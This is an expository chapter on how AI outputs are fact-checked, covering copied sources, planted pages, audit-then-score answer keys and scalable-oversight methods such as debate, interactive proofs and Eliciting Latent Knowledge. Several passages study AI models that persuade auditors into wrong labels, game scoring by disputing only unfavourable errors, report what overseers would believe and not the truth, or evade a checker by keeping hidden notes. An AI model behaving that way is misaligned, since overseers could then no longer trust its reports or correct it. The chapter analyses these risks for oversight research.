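Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard formula for how many independent sources a set of correlated sources is equivalent to. If the errors of *k* sources are normally distributed with equal variance and pairwise correlation *ρ*, the sources count as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For exact copies *ρ* is 1, so ten pages count as one. At *ρ* = 0.5, ten pages count as 1.8, and the total stays below 2 however many pages are added.

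Copies are common in the material that checkers search. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy in another outlet for 18.9% of them. Most of the copies in a labelled sample were agency stories, articles shared between papers with one owner, or syndicated pieces. Users of AI search tools encounter the same problem. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All 256 had passed an automatic check for correctness, but 33.2% cited several pages that came from a single origin.

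Metales and colleagues tested whether AI judges notice by writing 80 false claims about invented people and showing them to four models as reports from invented news outlets. The models could know nothing about these people, so they could rely only on the reports. The table gives the share of false claims each judge accepted.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
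|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small open models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash believed almost anything after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results look best, but apparently because it took the note as a warning, not because it counted the three copies as one report. A judge that counted them that way would have accepted about 64% of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected them all, and also rejected the true claims about invented people.

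Repeating a claim can also outweigh the authority of its source. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and things, each attributed to a source. Most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the same social media post appeared twice, all 13 chose its claim over the agency's. When the post appeared once but was attributed to two users, they still chose the agency's claim. The repeated text seems to have influenced them more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference.

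Removing the copies before they reach the judge is a more dependable remedy. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and gave the judge only the earliest report from each group of copies. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points.

That works only if the software recognises a copy. A text comparison linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it missed all 600 articles that language models had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore tried another test, which treats a report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its names, figures and quotations are missing from an earlier one. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independently reported articles. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared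 source such as an agency story, since journalists usually add details. Neither test can detect that two outlets have agreed on a lie if each writes it up separately.

Counting each source once can also give reports too little weight. If three historians each read Varga's parish register, they share a source, but each might catch a slip that the others made, so their three reports together are stronger evidence than one. Shao and colleagues calculated that, on a simple yes-or-no question, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.3. They then told models to count each source once, including in cases where the reports erred independently. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 such cases, and their probability estimates were further from the correct ones than without the instruction.

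### Circular citation and planted pages

Sometimes two sources appear to support each other only because one copied the claim from the other. A newspaper might take Varga's birth year, 1963, from the encyclopedia, and an editor might then cite the newspaper article in the encyclopedia as the source for that year. A checker can avoid being misled by looking for the earliest appearance of the claim and asking how its author knew.

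A hoax about an invented eye condition nearly completed such a circle. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that researchers published material about "bixonimania" and chatbots began to describe it as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the fake preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. According to Futurism, a technology news site, the journal retracted the article after *Nature* contacted it, and acknowledged "one reference to a fictitious disease" in its notice. Until then, a checker could have found the disease in a chatbot's answer, in preprints and in a reviewed article, all of which went back to one hoax.

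AI-written references add another layer of copying. Since many Grokipedia entries are near-copies of Wikipedia's, agreement between the two encyclopedias often adds nothing.

Other people plant pages for profit or politics, and one page can be enough to change a chatbot's answer. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, wrote on his own website that he was a champion hot-dog eater. According to Futurism, ChatGPT repeated the claim but Claude did not. When chatbots remarked that the page might be a joke, Germain added that it was not satire, which seemed to work. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explained why companies do this in earnest. He cited a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product of some kind, relied in about 44% of cases on a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

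The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper, works on a larger scale. Its roughly 150 websites produce no original reporting and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A claim that appears on thirty of these sites may still have a single author. DFRLab counted 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

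Researchers disagree about how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard used obscure prompts and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site. Almost all these references were in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. They therefore blame gaps in coverage, which they call data voids, more than deliberate manipulation.

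The two explanations are more compatible than that contrast suggests, because a planted page has the most influence when nobody else has written about its subject, as was the case with Germain's page. The test used only 13 different prompts, so it gives at best a rough idea of how often users would ask about such subjects.

The British think tank Demos found a different weakness when it tested five models in three languages on 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded this fake human rights organisation. In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed the foundation's material or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source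 was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. The models included GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI has since retired, so current products may do better. A checker had to find out who ran the foundation, because counting copies would not have helped.

Planted pages are a good reason to fix the sources in advance, as Niwa and colleagues did. A checker who accepts evidence from anywhere has to investigate where it came from in every dispute.

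### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues devised a procedure that lets a model dispute an answer key without letting it change the key by itself. They call it audit-then-score, and it works as follows:

1. Human experts label a set of claims and thereby create the first version of the answer key.
2. A challenger, which is an AI checker, gives its own verdict and reasons for every claim.
3. Where its verdict differs from the key, it submits a proposed correction with evidence.
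4. An auditor compares the challenger's reasons with those stored in the key and accepts the correction only if they are stronger.
5. The accepted corrections produce a new version of the key.
6. The challenger's original verdicts receive a score against the new version.

The researchers tried this on deep research reports, the long, cited surveys that AI models write after searching the web. They recruited PhD students who had published in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each student proposed research questions in their own specialty, had AI systems write reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports, which implies only about five students.

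The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among these sentences. They took 23 true ones from the reports and made 120 false ones by altering real sentences. One alteration swapped two studies' authors. Another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

They judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly without an AI challenger. They then audited three successively stronger challengers, and their accuracy rose to 80.4%, about 86% and 90.9%.

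In the first audit, the improvement came from students accepting most of the challenger's correct objections and resisting most of its wrong ones, so they were evidently doing more than deferring to it. The published percentages work out to 63 hidden claims on which the student and the challenger disagreed. The challenger was right about 40 of them, and the students accepted 32 of those corrections. It was wrong about the other 23, and the students gave way on four.

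The disagreement formula also fits these numbers. The students' key was wrong on 39% of the hidden claims and the challenger was right on 73%, so the formula predicts that the key was at fault in 63% of disputes. It was at fault in 40 of 63, which is also 63%. The students' and the challenger's errors seem to have been independent here, perhaps because they had different causes.

The final 90.9% is less impressive than it looks, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false and somebody who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students got only ten more claims right than that. Some of their improvement may have come from growing more suspicious, which raises scores when most claims are false.

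The students also saw the same reports and claims in each round, and no comparison group checked them a second and third time without AI help. Part of the 30-point gain may therefore come from practice and extra time. Still, 60.8% is a poor result for specialists who had chosen their own reports, and a good reason not to treat a first round of expert labels as final.

Auditing also took less time than labelling. The first round took 65.5% of the students' working time and the three audits together took the rest, because fewer claims needed attention each time.

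Huang and colleagues then used their checker, DeepFact-Eval, to look for errors in older answer keys. It disagreed with many labels in ExpertQA, a set of answers that specialists had graded. Experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict and sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28. In Factcheck-Bench, the researchers themselves judged that 32 of 36 disagreements probably came from faulty or ambiguous labels. The claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy, for instance, was labeled false there.

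### A model that argues in its own favour

A persuasive model could get correct answers in the key changed to match its own wrong ones. Auditors rely on the arguments they are shown, and an argument for a false claim can be convincing. In the first audit, the students gave way on four of the 23 claims where they had been right and the challenger wrong, although nobody had designed the challenger to deceive them. A model trained to win such disputes might succeed more often.

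Even a perfect auditor would not make the procedure neutral, because the auditor reviews only the entries the challenger disputes, and the challenger disputes only the errors that lower its score. If the key wrongly gives 1963 and the challenger also answers 1963, it raises no dispute and keeps the point.

This affects the scores that Huang and colleagues report. DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the last two audits, so it helped shape the labels they later used to score it. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, it reached 83.4%, against 69.1% for the best competing system and 56% for SAFE. The competitors could not dispute the labels, because the researchers allow challenges only from a system that beats DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. The lead is large enough that much of it is probably real, but the comparison would have been fairer if the competitors could have challenged the labels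 too.

The procedure includes safeguards. A challenger has to give evidence, and the key stores the reasons for each verdict, so a later challenger or a human reader can contest them. Each version of the key has a number and a list of changes. Scores refer to a particular version, which preserves much of the repeatability that defenders of a fixed source care about. The maintainers keep testing auditors on hidden claims and plan a new expert review whenever corrections have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

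The hidden claims are a good defence against an auditor who becomes too easily persuaded, because most of them are false and the auditor would start to accept them. An auditor who rejects too much would take longer to detect, because only 23 of the hidden claims are true. Huang and colleagues intend to hand routine auditing over to AI models, which would make the expert reviews more important. They also tried requiring a human and an AI auditor to agree on every change. This raised accuracy slightly in the second audit and lowered it slightly in the third, since it blocked good corrections as well as bad ones.

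None of these safeguards helps when the auditor cannot tell which argument is better. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with stored evidence, DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 29 labels. In 12 cases, the stored evidence did not support the label. For the other 17, experts compared the two sets of reasons without knowing which came from the model. They sided with the dataset on six and the model on four, and could not confidently decide the other seven.

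## The view that a checker can judge what it does not know

A model outputs the claim that 8,633 is not a prime number. A checker without a table of primes could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would find a divisor at the twenty-fourth prime, 89. If the model also outputs the factorization 89 × 97, the checker can confirm the claim with a single multiplication, without knowing the answer beforehand, consulting a source or trusting the model.

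The other two views rely on somebody already having the right answer, either in the chosen reference or in a better source. Researchers in scalable oversight try to do without one. They observe that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so a checker may be able to supervise a model that knows more. How much easier depends on the claim, since the judgment left to the checker ranges from almost none to a good deal.

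### Rerunning a calculation

Much of the internet's security depends on digital signatures that use elliptic curves, a kind of equation. The US standards agency NIST adopted a widely used set of these curves in 2000. Each curve comes with a seed, a string of 160 bits that a fixed formula turns into part of the equation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried seed after seed until it found a curve it could secretly break. According to the best available story, an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgot the wording.

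In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, the company's AI model, without mentioning the joke. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Claude solved it in under half an hour. Claude guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and found a clue in some of the seeds, where every 32-bit block began with a zero. Owen (2026) explains in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* that such a generator computes each number from the previous one and can run backwards. Claude ran it backwards from the seeds and arrived at clock times in 1997 and 1998.

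Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, could check it without following any of this reasoning. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a short program that sets the generator to a given time, reads 20 bytes at a time and tests whether each batch gives a valid curve. With the clock set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd batch is the published seed of the curve P-256.

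This could not have been a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even if Claude could have picked any second and any of the first 10,000 batches, it would have had about 630 billion strings to choose from. The number of possible seeds has 49 digits. The story about the joke was wrong, and a checker who used it as the reference would have rejected Claude's answer.

The program shows where the seeds came from, but it doesn't prove that the NSA couldn't have chosen a weak curve. Valsorda found that the agency had skipped about half of the usable batches, and nobody has worked out why. If it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 usable batches, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The technique that had worried cryptographers relied on 70 bits. This difference is a strong argument against a hidden weakness, but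 readers have to judge it for themselves because no program can confirm it.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians need a proof to show that a statement holds for infinitely many numbers, because rerunning a calculation can't show this. Somebody has to read the proof, but with a proof assistant such as Lean, a machine does most of the reading. The author writes the proof in a programming language, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

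In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. All were open in August 2026, so there was no answer key. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture. GPT-6 Astra settled two on a budget of $300 per problem, and four other models settled none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. It disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. Mathematicians have yet to fully understand these proofs, but they can already be confident that the results are correct.

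The checking program, Comparator, is designed to guard against cheating by the model. A model could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or add the conclusion as an assumption. Comparator therefore requires the statement and the definitions it depends on to match a trusted copy, and it allows only Lean's standard axioms. The benchmark's users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment it runs in.

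They also have to trust the statement. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, a flawless proof will settle the wrong question. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the statements from a public library and had AI write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain.

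A related difficulty arose when another team's program worked on Erdős problem 741, which concerns the density of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. That share may keep rising and falling as one counts higher, so mathematicians distinguish an upper density, a lower density and an exact density, which exists only if the other two agree. The program disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Lean can confirm both results but can't determine which density Erdős meant. PolitiFact made a similar mistake when it checked the order of the Nobel announcements instead of the order of the ceremony.

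Still, a person can review a short statement much more easily than a whole proof. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof. The later Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it includes a derivation of a known result that the Lean library lacked, but nobody has to read those lines to trust the proof.

### Splitting a claim into parts

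Varga's birth year can't be proved from axioms, so Lean can't check it. But a model might argue that Varga started school in September 1967 and that children in Szeged started at six. If both claims are true, she was born in 1960 or 1961, and the encyclopedia's 1963 is wrong. A checker who has never heard of her can look up the school register and the rule on starting age separately, and then judge whether the conclusion follows.

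*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, in which a person divides a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Its weakness is that errors add up. If an argument has twenty steps and the checker judges each correctly 95% of the time, the checker will get all twenty right only 36% of the time.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their ratings of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. If the model under review splits its own argument into steps, it can also choose steps that look harmless and leave out the one that fails.

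### Debate

In debate, a second model has an incentive to find the weak step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game for training models:

1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
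4. That model wins and the other loses.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport or compare every advantage of the two places, because the debaters raise the point the choice depends on.

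The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make the false statement fit everything the opponent might bring up, which often takes further lies, and the opponent needs to expose only one lie.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. She must also give a total for each half of the range. The true totals are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one is false. Bob points to a half with a false total, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check ten sums and test whether that number is prime, instead of testing all 1,024 numbers.

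### What the complexity result shows

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. On its own, such an algorithm can answer the questions in a class called P. If a model supplies an answer for it to check, it can settle the questions in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to verify.

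A debate adds an opponent. Alice can now win a two-step debate if there is some statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) comes out in her favour. With more turns the condition becomes

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …),

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

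The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always applies *H* correctly. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only". The theorem also does not show that training would lead real models to play the honest strategy. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the original paper mentions the competitive structure of the game without formally analysing it.

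*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, the debater who argues for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited time. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument, so they lose the advantage of going straight to the disputed point. Experiments are needed to find out whether human judges are reliable enough for debate to work.

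### Interactive proofs

Debate also assumes that one of the two models argues for the truth, which is a strong assumption when both might be unreliable. An interactive proof needs only one model, called the prover, and the checker doesn't have to trust it. The checker asks questions that the prover can't fully predict and uses the answers to decide whether to accept the claim.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the two standard conditions for such a system. *Completeness* means that an honest prover will very probably get a true claim accepted, so the system raises few false alarms. *Soundness* means that no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted, so the system has few misses.

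Freivalds' check, a well-known test for the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), shows how random questions help. The checker adds up a random selection of columns from the claimed product. The checker then adds up the same columns of the second original matrix and multiplies the first matrix by the result. The two totals will match if the claimed product is correct. If it contains an error, each round has at least a one-half chance of exposing it. Ten rounds let a wrong product through at most about once in a thousand attempts, and they take much less work than multiplying two large matrices.

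Classical theory treats the checker as an algorithm that never slips. Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who does. Their reviewer accepts a claim after enough checks have passed, rejects it as soon as one fails, and also rejects it if time runs out. Say that each check misses a false claim at most half the time, that the reviewer makes a mistake in 2% of checks, and that the model always answers adequately. The chances of acceptance are then as follows:

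| Checks required | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 52% | at least 98% |
| 5 | at most 3.8% | at least 90% |
| 10 | at most 0.14% | at least 82% |
| 20 | at most 0.0002% | at least 67% |

Each extra check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. A long review also tires the reviewer, who then makes more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can still be safer than one large one if splitting the work makes each check easy enough to offset the added risk of rejecting true claims.

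The method depends on knowing how likely a check is to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If the schedule has 200 requirements and violates one, the organiser needs about 460 random checks for a 90% chance of finding the violation. Checking every requirement once would be quicker and certain to find it. Random checks save work only if a single error makes many of the possible checks fail, as it does in Freivalds' check.

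Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, apply the idea to computations that rely on many outside judgments, including human ones. Their example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and determines which laws the company has violated. In theory, questioning a single prover can settle as many problems as a debate. But the classical theorem behind this, unlike the theorem about debate, does not carry over to computations that call on a "black box" whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as human judgment.

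Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only *robust* results, which stay the same even if a small share of the judgments change. For a robust result to be false, more than that share of the judgments must be wrong, so a random sample will probably include a wrong one. If the share is 1%, a sample of 300 judgments misses all the wrong ones about 5% of the time.

A cheating model could try to adapt its answers to what the checker has already asked. But the checker controls the computer and can restore the model to a saved state before each question, so the model never learns about the other questions. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't reset. In an experiment where a small image classifier supplied up to 67 million judgments, the checker had to consult it only about 76 times.

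Varga's birth year is not robust in this sense. It may depend on a single entry in one register, and a random sample of other records would not help to establish it.

### Telling the checker what it already believes

Most of these methods still leave the checker something to judge alone, such as a single step or the last disputed point in a debate. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, considers what happens when that judgment is wrong. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond but make the camera show it still in place, so the people would see nothing wrong even if the AI knew about the theft.

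The developers therefore want to train the AI to answer questions about the vault truthfully, but they can reward only the answers they believe are right. One model might learn to report what it knows, while another might learn to predict and report what a person watching the screen would conclude. The two models give the same answers when the developers judge correctly, but the second scores higher when the thief has fooled the developers.

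More examples of the same sort don't help, because both models pass them all. The models differ only in cases that people would misjudge, which is where people most need the AI's knowledge. A model trained this way on the verdicts of encyclopedia readers might give Varga's birth year as 1963 even if it had learned that this was wrong.

Debate has a similar weakness. Irving and colleagues worry about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. People tend to judge arguments by whether they agree with the conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. If the opponent can't overcome that bias, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the judge the falsehood.

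Zhang and colleagues note that the formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. At best, then, such a debate reaches the verdict that the judge's own basic judgments imply. The theorems do not rule out a wrong verdict when those judgments are mistaken.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate can also fail with an unbiased judge, because a false argument may have a flaw that neither side can locate. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it came up in experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers. A quick test shows that the product of two very large primes is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

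Alice claims that the product is prime. She divides the range where its smaller factor must lie into ten intervals and says of each that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but not which one. If he challenges an interval that doesn't contain the factor, Alice's statement is true and she wins. If he challenges the one that does, she divides it into ten again. He has a one in ten chance in each round and has to guess right every time. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can defend the lie without hiding anything.

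In this case the judge could run the quick test. The worry is about arguments that have no such test. A model might have good reason to think a long engineering argument is wrong, because similar designs have failed, but still be unable to identify the faulty step.

### Facts that nobody can test

Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Many ordinary facts are like that. If Varga's birth certificate has burned and her school kept no registers, the checker has no calculation to rerun and no argument to break into steps. One debater says she was born in 1961, the other says 1963, and both can make up plausible reasons.

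A model may still have learned the right year from a web page that has since disappeared. Much of what large models have learned and their references lack is of this kind. For instance, the names of the challenges in the Chinese hacking contest that Li asked about can't be derived from anything else.

### A novice and two experts

Philosophers considered a similar problem well before chatbots. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice can't judge directly, and he examined five kinds of evidence.

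The novice can listen to the experts argue and, even without understanding their premises, may notice that one answers every objection while the other evades them. Goldman regarded this as an indirect sign of expertise, since it may show only that the expert is good at debating. The sign is less reliable when the expert is a model trained to win debates, because the model has practised that skill.

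The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman argued that followers who would repeat whatever their leader said add no evidence beyond the leader's word. For the same reason, copied web pages and further copies of the same model add no evidence.

The novice can also rely on credentials, but then has to trust whoever awarded them. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a benchmark score, which depends on an answer key. The novice can look for interests and biases too, which helps if only one expert stands to gain from a particular answer, but in a debate both models gain from winning.

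Goldman was most hopeful about track records. A novice can sometimes tell whether an expert has been right before without expert knowledge, because some claims become easy to check with time. A person who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still watch for it at the predicted time. Claude's answer about the seeds likewise counts in its favour, because anyone can now reproduce it.

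But a record is useful only if the new question resembles the old ones, as Li's results on obscure facts illustrate. The problem is worse in the diamond example, because a model that merely tells people what they would conclude has a perfect record on every question they can judge correctly. Goldman concluded that novices sometimes have good grounds for choosing an expert but often lack the evidence they would need.

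### Betting on the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer the problem of obfuscated arguments with a different kind of debate. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each part and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach something a human can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she has the direction right.

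In the prime example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. He then gives each of Alice's ten statements a 90% chance of being true, while rejecting her conclusion that the number is prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably pick a true statement, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she tries the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to at most one point. She gains very little, even though Bob never found the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this in general with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

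But Bob can also use low probabilities to defeat a true argument. An honest Alice is sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 10.

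With *d* levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), out of a maximum of 1 per round. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the chain. Training on such small differences could be difficult. The bound on Bob's effort also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion. Bob's actual effort may be far below this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

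This kind of debate rejects a true argument that is unstable, because it can't distinguish it from a false one. It accepts more false alarms to avoid misses. Alice can often protect herself by offering overlapping evidence, such as many tests of a piece of software, none decisive alone. She can't do this when an argument has only one possible line of proof. The version of the theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

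Prover-estimator debate still ends with a human judgment and assumes that this judgment is correct, so it doesn't solve the problem of the diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggested several ways to train a model to report what it knows, and found a possible way for each to fail. Recomputation and machine-checked proof largely avoid the problem because they don't depend on what the checker finds convincing. For example, if Claude had invented a plausible origin for the seeds, Valsorda's program would have printed the wrong numbers.

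### Withholding a verdict

When a birth year is undocumented, the best available answer may be that nobody can tell. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a model that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission. Otherwise, a model could win any debate by claiming that the question was too hard. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank with confidence. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska puts in doubt.

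Under this rule, a debater who argues for "not enough information" about Varga's birth year should beat one who argues for 1961, even if 1961 is right. This keeps invented dates from winning, but it gives no credit to a model that knows the date. A checker can at least record the claim as undecided instead of false. The reviewer in Zhang and colleagues' procedure rejects any claim still unsettled when time runs out.

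Irving and colleagues warn that developers can only partly measure whether models admit ignorance at the right times. Developers would notice if models admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a model that answered confidently when it should have admitted ignorance, if its opponent could not show that the answer was unjustified.

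## How often the reference is the one in error

Whether to believe a model over a reference depends partly on how often the reference is wrong. Researchers have measured this by rechecking entries in encyclopedias and answer keys. The error rates they found range from about 3% to more than 60%, largely because they counted different things. Some counted outdated answers, like the page that still lists Kemény as head of the Tisza Institute, while others counted answers that were never right, like 1963 as the year of Varga's birth.

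### Answers that went out of date

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five sets of questions that developers widely use to test what models know. One of them, SelfAware, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses the point.

A language model first picked out the questions whose answers can change. A search program then looked up the current answers, starting with Wikipedia and moving on to Google where Wikipedia had nothing suitable. Eight models answered the same questions, which left three answers to compare for each one: the key's, the current one and the model's. From these, Jiang and colleagues computed three measures:

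- The *dataset drift score* is the share of questions for which the key differs from the current answer.
- The *evaluation misleading rate* is the share for which the model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong.
- The *temporal alignment gap* is the share of questions on which the model matches the current answer, minus the share on which it matches the key.

Suppose a test has 100 changeable questions and 30 of the answers in its key are out of date. On those 30, a model gives the current answer 12 times, the old answer 8 times and some other answer 10 times. On the other 70, it is right 50 times. The drift score is then 30% and the misleading rate is 12%. The model matches the current answers 62 times and the key 58 times, so the gap is +4 points. The gap can be zero even when the key is out of date, as it would be here if the model gave ten current answers and ten old ones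 on those 30 questions.

The results describe the five sets as of July 2025:

| Question set | Released | Answers out of date | Current answers marked wrong, GPT-4o-mini | Current answers marked wrong, seven other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% | 9–18% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% | 10–16% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% | 8–19% |
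| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% | 11–22% |

These percentages cover only the questions whose answers can change over time. If those questions make up a tenth of a test and 24% of them have stale answers, 2.4% of the whole answer key is stale.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that answer keys go out of date as they get older. This must be true of any single key, but age is a poor predictor of drift across the five sets. TriviaQA came out five years before TruthfulQA and has the same drift, and Natural Questions has the least of all. A release date can also understate the age of the questions, since SelfAware took questions from datasets published between 2016 and 2018.

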